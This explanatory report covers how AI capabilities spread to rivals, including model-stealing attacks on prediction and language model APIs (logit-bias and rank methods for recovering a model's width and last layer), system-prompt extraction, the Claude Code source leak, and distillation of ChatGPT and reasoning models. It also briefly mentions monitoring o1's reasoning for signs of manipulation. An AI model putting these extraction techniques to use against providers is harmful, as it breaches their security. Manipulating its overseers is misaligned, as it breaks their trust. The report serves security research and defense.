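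For antibodies, the answer depends on who ran the test. OpenDDE scored 59.4% on FoldBench in tests by Jang and colleagues and 70.0% in its developers' own. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports 76.1%, slightly above Isomorphic's figure for IsoDDE. Tamarind sells access to these models, though it writes that it expected the developers' claims to fail. One likely reason for the spread is the number of candidate structures generated in each test. The models can generate many and pick the one they rate highest, and Hua and colleagues found that OpenDDE improved with more candidates. Jang and colleagues allowed 25 for each case. Nobody outside Isomorphic can compare OpenDDE and IsoDDE under equal conditions, because they don't have access to IsoDDE.

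An open model may therefore have matched IsoDDE on ordinary antibody predictions by July 2026, five months after the announcement. By early December, almost ten months after the announcement, no public model had matched its reported results on unfamiliar ligands. In November, *STORM* still listed IsoDDE as having the highest reported scores on several tests of binding strength, but argued that the undisclosed training data makes a fair comparison impossible. Both lags are counted from the announcement, and Isomorphic had the system for an unknown time before that.

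A private rival could also have caught up unnoticed. The developers of Boltz founded a company in January 2026. Its chief executive, Gabriele Corso, said after Isomorphic's announcement that the rest of the field would soon have a much better model. By June he was presenting proprietary work alongside the open models, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI for Science* (2026).

Isomorphic Labs' lead has attracted investment sooner than it has produced medicines. On 17 November 2026, the company announced that it had raised $5 billion, partly to develop IsoDDE further. It reported positive preclinical results but was still preparing its first clinical trials.

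### Public and private data

The fast reproductions depended on the PDB, where laboratories have deposited structures for more than 50 years. Cancer Grand Challenges notes that Boltz-2 learned structures from the PDB, as AlphaFold had, and binding strength from PubChem, another public database. A follower who had worked out the method could therefore train on much the same measurements as DeepMind. It might not need all of them, since OpenFold's developers found that the network still generalised well when they trained it on a much smaller and less varied set.

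It also helped that DeepMind had earlier published predictions for millions of proteins under an open licence, so followers could legally train on them. In one stage of OpenDDE's training, only 38% of the examples came from collections of measured structures, and most of the rest were structures predicted by earlier models. The ban on training with AlphaFold 3's outputs did not apply to these older predictions.

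Private data could make copying harder. Drug companies hold many unpublished structures of their candidate drugs bound to proteins, which a follower can't get from a paper. Diego del Alamo, of Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried extensively to get such data, so outsiders could not tell how much it had contributed to IsoDDE. Isomorphic's director of machine learning told Scientific American that the company uses public data, synthetic data and sources it tries to license. Its president, Max Jaderberg, added that versions of IsoDDE other than the one in the technical report include different data, and that some of these versions were built for work with partners.

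Corso doubted that private data was essential to the published results, because his own team was still making gains with public data. He has a commercial interest in being right, but OpenDDE's antibody results support his view, since its developers used public sources and only measured structures from before October 2021. They also found that a model's success with pairs of proteins is a poor predictor of its success with ligands, so the antibody results do not settle whether private data explains IsoDDE's lead on ligands.

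New public measurements could narrow that lead even if private data does explain it. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the OpenBind project released 717 new structures of proteins with bound ligands, along with an open model. But each structure takes laboratory work, so a follower without access to drug companies' archives would have to pay for new measurements or wait for others to publish theirs.

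## What an API gives away about the model behind it

Isomorphic Labs can hide how IsoDDE works because it doesn't sell access to it. A company that offers a model through an API lets customers choose the inputs and study the numbers that come back. Outsiders have used those numbers to compute every weight in simple models. They have also recovered the last layer of language models and some facts about their size, but not the abilities that make a model worth copying.

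### Simple models copied exactly

In 2016, Amazon, Google, BigML and other companies offered to train small models on a customer's data and answer queries about new cases. Some services let the customer charge other people for each query. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a user could reconstruct such a model from its answers. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts.

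One common type, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + b)}}$$

The services returned this probability to many decimal places. Computing ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) recovers the total, so every answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. Suppose a model with one input returns 0.27 for *x* = 0 and 0.73 for *x* = 1. The first answer means *b* is about −1, and the second means *w* + *b* is about 1, so *w* is about 2. Recovering a model with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 on average, which would have cost less than 10 cents at Google's prices.

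On Amazon's service, the researchers copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries and a model trained on census data with 1,485. BigML offered decision trees, which sort cases through a chain of simple tests. Because trees don't yield equations, the researchers used the confidence value to tell which branch a case had ended up in, and changed one input at a time to find where the branches divided. Copying two trees took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies matched the originals' answers on every input they tried.

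Neural networks were harder to copy. For one with 2,225 weights, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases. Withholding the confidence values raised the number of queries needed by up to 100 times but did not prevent copying.

### How scores reveal a model's width

These methods do not scale to a language model with billions of weights, but its final step is still simple. The lower layers produce a list of numbers, the hidden vector **v**. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

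$$\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{v}$$

The length of **v**, called the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary size. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, the last layer turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to measure the width of closed models and recover the matrix.

A made-up model with a four-word vocabulary and a hidden width of two shows the principle. Its last layer uses the first hidden number as the score for "cup", the second for "mug", their sum for "shoe" and their difference for "hat".

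| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | cup | mug | shoe | hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can work out that the third row is twice the first plus the second. Any new prompt will also give a combination of the first two rows, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. The *rank* of the table is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is two, which is the width of the model.

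The rows also determine the last layer, but only up to a linear change. If the hidden numbers were half as large and the last layer doubled them, the scores would be the same. In general, for any invertible matrix *G*,

$$W\mathbf{v} = (WG)(G^{-1}\mathbf{v})$$

so the outsider obtains *WG* without knowing *G*.

In a real model, rounding errors keep any row from being an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much the scores vary in each independent direction and looked for the point where the variation drops almost to zero. They tried this on six open-weight models, whose widths they could check, and the result was exact or off by one for five of them. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, has a width of 768 and they measured 757, but further tests showed that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

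### What OpenAI's models gave away

OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also accepted a *logit bias*, a number that the customer could add to a token's score, for example to stop the model from using a certain word. With a large enough bias, a customer could raise an unlikely token into the top five, see its log probability, and calculate what it would have been without the bias. Many such requests would recover the full list of scores.

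With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured the widths of five of its models. OpenAI confirmed all five measurements but asked the team not to publish those for the GPT-3.5 models, which were still in use.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
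| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, the team recovered the whole matrix, up to the linear change, with very small errors. It did not try this on the other three models, in order to protect their weights. Although the prices are low, measuring the width of a GPT-3.5 model took up to 40 million requests, which a provider could notice or limit.

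The team's post about the work, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes how the companies responded. The researchers had thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They warned the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

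In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that a bias still influenced which tokens the model produced but no longer changed the returned log probabilities. OpenAI's change made the attack more expensive but still possible. An outsider can raise a token's bias step by step until the model picks it, and the bias required shows how far the token's score was below the top token's. Carlini and colleagues estimate that having both logit bias and log probabilities makes the attack about ten times cheaper.

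Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for less than $1,000. The variation in these lists dropped off between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions, but they guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty responses can only push the measurement up. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion weights, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. The total could be much higher if the model was a *mixture of experts*, a design in which each token passes through only some of the weights. Their estimate of the number of weights therefore depends more on what was normal for other models than on the measurement.

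Carlini's team treated the leak as a security flaw, while Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should consider leaving it unfixed. Customers can use the set of score lists that a model can produce as a signature to check what they are paying for. If the scores change but still fit the old signature, the provider has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes completely, the provider has probably retrained all of it. Finlayson and colleagues argued that this benefit outweighs the harm, because knowing the model's width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model.

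### Why the method stops at the last layer

The last layer contains a small share of a large model's weights, roughly 2% in LLaMA 7B (about 131 million weights) and about 0.4% in LLaMA 65B. A rival with a perfect copy of *W* would still need the layers that compute the hidden vector, which contain most of what the model has learned. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. They also saw no obvious way to extract the next one, because the lower layers are not linear.

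Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that the outputs often don't contain the information needed to recover the missing weights. Queries only provide evidence about the parts of a network that they exercise, so no calculation can recover a weight that never affects the output. In a toy network, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one lower matrix belonged to directions that no input used, and changing the matrix in those directions left every output the same. The share could be very different in a real model, which receives far more varied inputs.

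However, a copy can behave like the original without having the same weights, and recent theory on copying behaviour is more favourable to copiers. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built larger tables, with prompts along one side and possible responses along the other, and found that these also had approximately low rank. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), by the same researchers, proves that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this structure from its scores. "Efficient" here means that the work doesn't grow exponentially, but it could still cost more than any rival would pay. The algorithm also needs the kind of output that providers have been restricting.

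Some APIs still return log probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still offered them in October 2025, and only for a handful of models. But two months later, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reported a test of OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers. Of the 710 model endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, including some run by xAI and Microsoft's Azure.

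*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows that the log probabilities in a single API response can reveal how precisely a model stores its scores. Each log probability is a token's score minus a constant shared by all tokens. Suppose a format could store only multiples of 0.25, and the API returned −0.31, −1.06 and −2.56. Adding 0.31 to each gives 0, −0.75 and −2.25, which are all multiples of 0.25. With 20 values, such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The team found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit scores, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

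*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) examines whether an outsider can recover the scores when an API returns only the chosen tokens, without log probabilities, but still accepts a bias. As a defense, *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores so that nobody can measure their rank accurately. Plain random noise may not be enough to hide the model's width. In Khilar's toy model, it blurred the recovered matrix but left the width readable at every noise level tested. Carlini and colleagues suggested adding false dimensions instead, and made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide. Doing this would mislead anyone who inferred the model's size from its width.

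### Estimating size from speed and knowledge

Ordinary customers can estimate a model's size without recovering any scores. To produce a token, the computer has to read all the weights that the token uses from memory. Suppose a machine can read 8 trillion bytes per second and a customer receives 80 tokens per second. The machine then reads at most 100 billion bytes per token, enough for 100 billion one-byte weights. If the developer has compressed the weights to half a byte each, the limit is 200 billion, and spreading the model over two machines doubles it again. Price also helps, but only if the customer can guess the profit margin and how many requests the developer processes together. Epoch AI has estimated model sizes from speed and price, with an uncertainty of at least a factor of two.

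Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates a model's size from what it knows. Better training can make a small model reason as well as an older, larger one, but a model can't work out facts like the founding year of an obscure museum. It has to store them, and storing more facts takes more weights. Li tested 93 open-weight models of known size on about 1,300 questions of varying obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the share of correct answers. Applying this relationship to a closed model's score gives an estimate of its size.

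| Model | Correct answers | Estimated weights | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

The ranges are too wide to show which of the top two models is larger. Only two of the open-weight models with known sizes have trillions of weights, so the highest estimates are the least certain. Opus 4.8 declines to answer far more often than earlier versions, and the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so its low estimate probably doesn't mean that Anthropic shrank the model. Among the open-weight models, half of the estimates were within a factor of about 1.5 of the true size, but the estimate for one model with 70 billion weights was seven times its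 true size.

Speed depends on the number of weights a model uses for each token, while Li found that knowledge follows its total number of weights more closely. A rival could in principle compare size estimates based on speed and knowledge to judge whether a model is a mixture of experts, though with errors this large only a big difference would be strong evidence.

Wrong answers can also reveal whether two models share weights, because independently trained models almost never make the same mistake about an obscure fact. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the obscure questions that both got wrong, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same weights. Pro also scored barely higher on factual knowledge than the standard version. A competitor could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had made its premium product with further training and longer computation, not a larger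 model. By contrast, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 shared few wrong answers, as did each later pair of consecutive versions up to GPT-5.4. This fits separate training runs, but Li had only 11 to 48 questions per pair that both models got wrong, and could not rule out heavy changes to an existing model.

### Learning how the product works

Much of an AI product consists of instructions and software around the model. Developers usually place a *system prompt*, a hidden set of instructions, before the customer's text. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on commercial AI services, notes that simple text requests have reliably extracted these prompts, including from products in use. Log probabilities can also reveal them, because hidden instructions change the probability of each next word. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses these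 changes to reconstruct the instructions. A system prompt can show which tools a product has and what rules its developer wrote for them, and a rival can reuse the text directly.

Software that runs on customers' computers is even more exposed. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code runs on the customer's machine and sends requests to a Claude model. On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that links the compact code users run to the readable code its programmers wrote. According to TechSpot (2026), anyone could use the file to reconstruct about 512,000 lines of code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the code covered the tool's agent architecture, its connections to other tools and how it carries out tasks.

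Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the faulty version was no longer available for download. But InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that within hours users had put the complete code on GitHub, where it gathered tens of thousands of stars and copies. The blog Botmonster Tech, in *The Claude Code source leak* (2026), adds that a rewrite in Python and Rust soon became popular. This was the second such leak, and NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic had fixed a similar exposure in 2025.

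Competitors could now read design choices they would otherwise have had to infer by watching Claude Code work. They did not get Claude's weights, so a copy of the tool still needs a capable model.

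## The 2023 imitations of ChatGPT

In March 2023, two groups of university researchers trained small language models on text from OpenAI's models and reported that the copies came close to the originals. Two months later, another group found that such copies had picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its ability. Since then, developers have made distillation far more effective by starting from better pretrained models and training them on reasoning traces.

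### Alpaca and Vicuna

On 13 March 2023, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, Meta's pretrained model with 7 billion weights. To make the training data, they gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 examples from a set of 175 human-written instructions and had it produce 52,000 new instructions with answers (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). This cost less than $500. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

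Five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which model wrote which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The claim of near parity therefore concerned text-davinci-003, not ChatGPT, and it rested on everyday requests such as writing emails and social media posts. The team warned that Alpaca often made up facts, even compared with text-davinci-003, and gave an example in which it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

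A team based mainly at American universities followed with Vicuna on 30 March. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team trained LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training cost about $300, and the team didn't have to buy answers from OpenAI because the conversations were already public.

GPT-4 scored both models' answers to 80 questions, marking each answer out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The team announced "90%* ChatGPT Quality", with the asterisk leading to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

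The 92% figure is hard to interpret. GPT-4 marked the answers in pairs, and Vicuna's total ranged from 638 when paired with ChatGPT to 704 when paired with Alpaca. Even LLaMA without fine-tuning scored 513, so 92% of ChatGPT's marks did not mean 92% of its ability. The Vicuna team also noticed that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code. Its follow-up paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), reports that strong models agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. This agreement doesn't show that the models' marks were correct, because a model that agrees with people will also share their mistakes.

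### Style without the ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built imitations of ChatGPT to see what such models learned. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights), LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had shared online.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated around 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more.

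Results on standard tests were very different. Training on general conversations left accuracy unchanged or lowered it on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and Natural Questions (factual questions). Adding more conversations did not help on any of them. The table shows the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
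|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

The last row shows that imitation worked on a task the data covered. Training LLaMA 13B on a few thousand well-chosen examples closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT.

The general conversations mostly taught LLaMA to copy ChatGPT's style. On prompts where ChatGPT had answered with a list, LLaMA wrote a list 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. ChatGPT itself wrote a list 83% of the time when the researchers asked it again. GPT-4 judged 98% of the trained model's answers to be authoritative in tone, up from 57%.

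This explains why the raters were so generous. Someone who doesn't know a subject and has only a few minutes can judge whether an answer is clear and confident but can't easily check its facts. In one example, the researchers asked how one method of reinforcement learning improves on another. ChatGPT and the copy both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the copy's was completely wrong. The researchers had left coding prompts out of the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably.

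Style can still be useful. The copies learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did, and they produced less toxic text than LLaMA.

### Better base models or more data

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models (the pretrained models that they fine-tune) instead of collecting more imitation data. In their view, a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. Their imitation data was perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining data, too little to add much knowledge. Imitation could even do harm, because a model trained to repeat facts that nothing else in its training supports may learn to guess.

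Their own results support this for general conversations, where test scores and ratings rose with larger base models but stayed roughly flat with more data. The evidence is weaker for data that covered the task. Fine-tuning on the targeted questions raised LLaMA 7B's score on Natural Questions to 22, above the 20 that LLaMA 13B scored without fine-tuning.

The researchers also used size as a stand-in for quality, although models of the same size can differ in quality. *LIMO* (2025) compares an older and a newer model from Alibaba's Qwen family, each with 32 billion weights, after the same fine-tuning on a small set of worked solutions. The older one solved 10.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, and the newer one solved 57.1%. Some of that gap probably existed before the fine-tuning.

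*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this more broadly by training five base models on solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems by each of 11 teachers. Scores differed by 40 to 52 percentage points between the best and worst students of the same teacher, but by only 14 to 23 points between the best and worst teachers for the same student. The choice of base model therefore mattered more than the choice of teacher, as the 2023 argument would predict. But more imitation data helped a great deal once the data contained the teacher's reasoning.

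### From answers to reasoning

*TraceForge* (2026) recounts that Microsoft trained Orca in 2023 on explanations written by larger models. Orca gained more from these explanations than earlier imitations of ChatGPT had from ordinary answers. For example, if three pens cost £2 and the question is what twelve cost, an explanation that divides twelve by three and multiplies by two shows the student model a method it can use on the next problem, which the answer "£8" alone does not.

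Reasoning traces are much longer and include the teacher's false starts and checks. In 2025, open-weight reasoning models made such traces widely available, and DeepSeek released small models distilled from its R1. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on what makes good training data. In most of them, the researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 31,600 examples and varied one choice at a time, such as the source of the questions or the teacher.

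For the final model, they used 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. The teacher was QwQ-32B, an open-weight model also from Alibaba. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 8.0 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 (programming) | 16.3 | 51.7 | 67.2 |
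| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24.6 | 53.7 | 65.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice (expert questions) | 12.7 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Average of 12 tests | 24.0 | 55.3 | 64.2 |

The student closed more than three quarters of the average gap to its teacher. It gained nothing on Humanity's Last Exam, where the teacher did no better than the untrained student.

The effort also used far more compute and data than the 2023 imitations. Training took 25,000 GPU-hours, about 1,000 times as many as Alpaca's. Traces in a sample of the data averaged about 11,600 tokens. If that is typical, the full set has roughly 14 billion tokens, about 90 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used.

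Guha and colleagues also isolated the effect of the traces. A student trained on 12,000 full examples solved 84.0% of MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. When the researchers removed the parts where the teacher reconsidered its work, the average trace shrank to about 330 tokens and the student's score fell to 61.8%, below the 70.8% it had scored before this training.

Students trained on reasoning traces still partly copy the teacher's manner. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that training on incorrect solutions did little harm as long as the traces kept their structure. But copying a habit of checking and correcting work produces more right answers, unlike copying a habit of writing lists. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes accuracy (how often a model is right) from capability (which problems it can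 solve given many attempts). Learning the teacher's reasoning patterns alone improved accuracy but not capability, which rose only when the data also contained new knowledge. This fits the 2023 view that fine-tuning mostly draws out what a base model already knows.

Training on reasoning traces can also improve a model in subjects the traces don't cover, which did not happen with the 2023 copies. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 20,000 mathematics traces improved from 17.6% to 44.5% in programming and from 28.6% to 53.5% on GPQA Diamond. Both scores fell sharply early in training before they recovered, so the traces would have appeared harmful if training had stopped sooner.

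Gudibande and colleagues also expected the teacher's ability to roughly limit the student's. Guha and colleagues found an exception in a narrow legal task, labelling US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. The teacher, R1, was right 73.9% of the time, and a small student trained on its traces reached 81.9%. The researchers asked R1 about each case five times and discarded traces that disagreed with the majority, which probably removed many of its mistakes.

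Models with good scores still had weaknesses. OpenThinker-32B, an earlier model from the project, solved some versions of a simple logic puzzle almost every time and another version almost never, though the versions differed only in details such as the numbers. After training, the final 7-billion-weight model also gave fully harmful answers to 55.5% of a set of dangerous requests, up from 14.5% before. Guha and colleagues used no safety data, whereas the 2023 copies were trained on ChatGPT conversations that included refusals.

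### The strongest model is not always the best teacher

Guha and colleagues compared teacher models and got better students from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 itself scored slightly higher on average and 22 points higher on one science test. With mathematics data, QwQ's student averaged 44.2% and R1's averaged 41.6%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was mostly a worse teacher than R1. When R1 and Claude answered the same 1,000 or so questions, the student trained on R1's traces scored 95.4% on MATH500 and the one trained on Claude's scored 87.0%.

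Xu, Jiang and colleagues had already seen this pattern with ordinary answers, across 20 teachers and five base models, in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024). Some of Yang and colleagues' results show how much depends on the pairing of teacher and student. The scores are average percentages over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B as student | Qwen-2.5-7B as student | LLaMA-3.1-8B as student |
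|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 15.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 28.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 27.1 |

Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, with 4 billion weights, taught about as well as R1, which has 671 billion. Yang and colleagues think a trace works best when it is new to the student but still close to how the student might write. To measure this, they list the possible tokens at each step from the most to the least likely according to the student, and compute

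$$\frac{\text{average place of the teacher's tokens in the list}}{\text{average of } -\log p(\text{teacher's token})}$$

where lower is better. A token with a probability of 0.9 in first place gives 1/0.11, or about 9.5, and teaches the student little. One with a probability of 0.0001 in 500th place gives about 54 and is too foreign. A token in second place with a probability of 0.1 gives about 0.9. Across the five students, this ratio had an average correlation of 0.86 in strength with the results of training, so a developer can use it to compare teachers before paying for a full run.

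The pattern also appears in *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with tools. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 traces from GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, and raised its average on seven tests from 22.8% to 44.8%. Before choosing GLM-4.7, they tried five teachers on a smaller student. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five, but the student trained on its traces averaged 12%, while students of the other four, all Chinese open-weight models, averaged 16% to 19%. One possible reason is that OpenAI withholds its models' full reasoning traces.

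A stronger teacher sometimes helps. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's paper on small models, reports that the weaker of two teachers gave better results in pretraining, but that a stronger teacher improved results in the later stages of training.

Raoof and colleagues also measured how distillation combines with reinforcement learning. On three agent tests, reinforcement learning alone raised the score of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model from 2.7% to 3.6%. A version that had first learned from GLM-4.7's traces rose from 15.1% to 21.7%. Lambert expects distillation's share of final performance to keep shrinking as developers do more reinforcement learning. Lambert also suggests that open-weight models may be easier to distil from, in which case a rival would have less need for access to Claude or GPT.

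## From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek-R1

People dispute whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI in making DeepSeek-R1, the teacher of several small reasoning models described above. The Chinese company released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming. DeepSeek probably did not need OpenAI's outputs to reach that level, though nobody outside the company can check its training data.

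### What OpenAI made public

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, to ChatGPT users and selected API customers the same day. The launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), explains in general terms how large-scale reinforcement learning teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively. In training, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one failed.

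Two graphs in the post show that o1's accuracy on AIME mathematics problems rose steadily as more computing power went into reinforcement learning and into each answer. On the 2024 problems, GPT-4o solved 9.3% at the first attempt, o1-preview 44.6% and the full o1 74.4%.

The post also showed o1-preview's chain of thought on several difficult problems. For all other requests, OpenAI hid the reasoning trace and displayed a summary written by a model. It wanted to monitor the raw trace for signs of manipulation. To do that, it had to avoid training the trace to follow its content rules, and it did not want users to see a trace without that training. It also cited "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding the trace. OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, the practice problems, the rules for scoring answers or the size of the model.

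Outsiders could still work out a fair amount about how o1 worked. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* connected it to the "think step by step" prompts that researchers had discussed since 2022. *o1 a technical primer* concluded that reinforcement learning had trained o1 to explore alternatives within its own text, without a separate search program like AlphaZero's. A rival who accepted this could skip building a search procedure and concentrate on reinforcement learning.

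### The first followers

Several developers released reasoning models within months. The table counts days from the announcement of o1.

| Date | Model | Developer | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
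| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 130 |

The earliest of these were only partial matches. QwQ-32B-Preview solved 50.0% of the AIME problems in DeepSeek's tests, slightly more than OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. But it scored only 54.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview.

Release dates may also overstate how long the work took. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, so if the rumour is true, most of the delay came after it had a working method.

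### R1-Zero learns by trial and error

DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). The researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples would limit the strategies the model could discover.

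The practice problems had answers that a program could check. The paper's supplement lists about 26,000 problems in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The model earned a further reward for separating its reasoning from its answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

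For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts. The training procedure then compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

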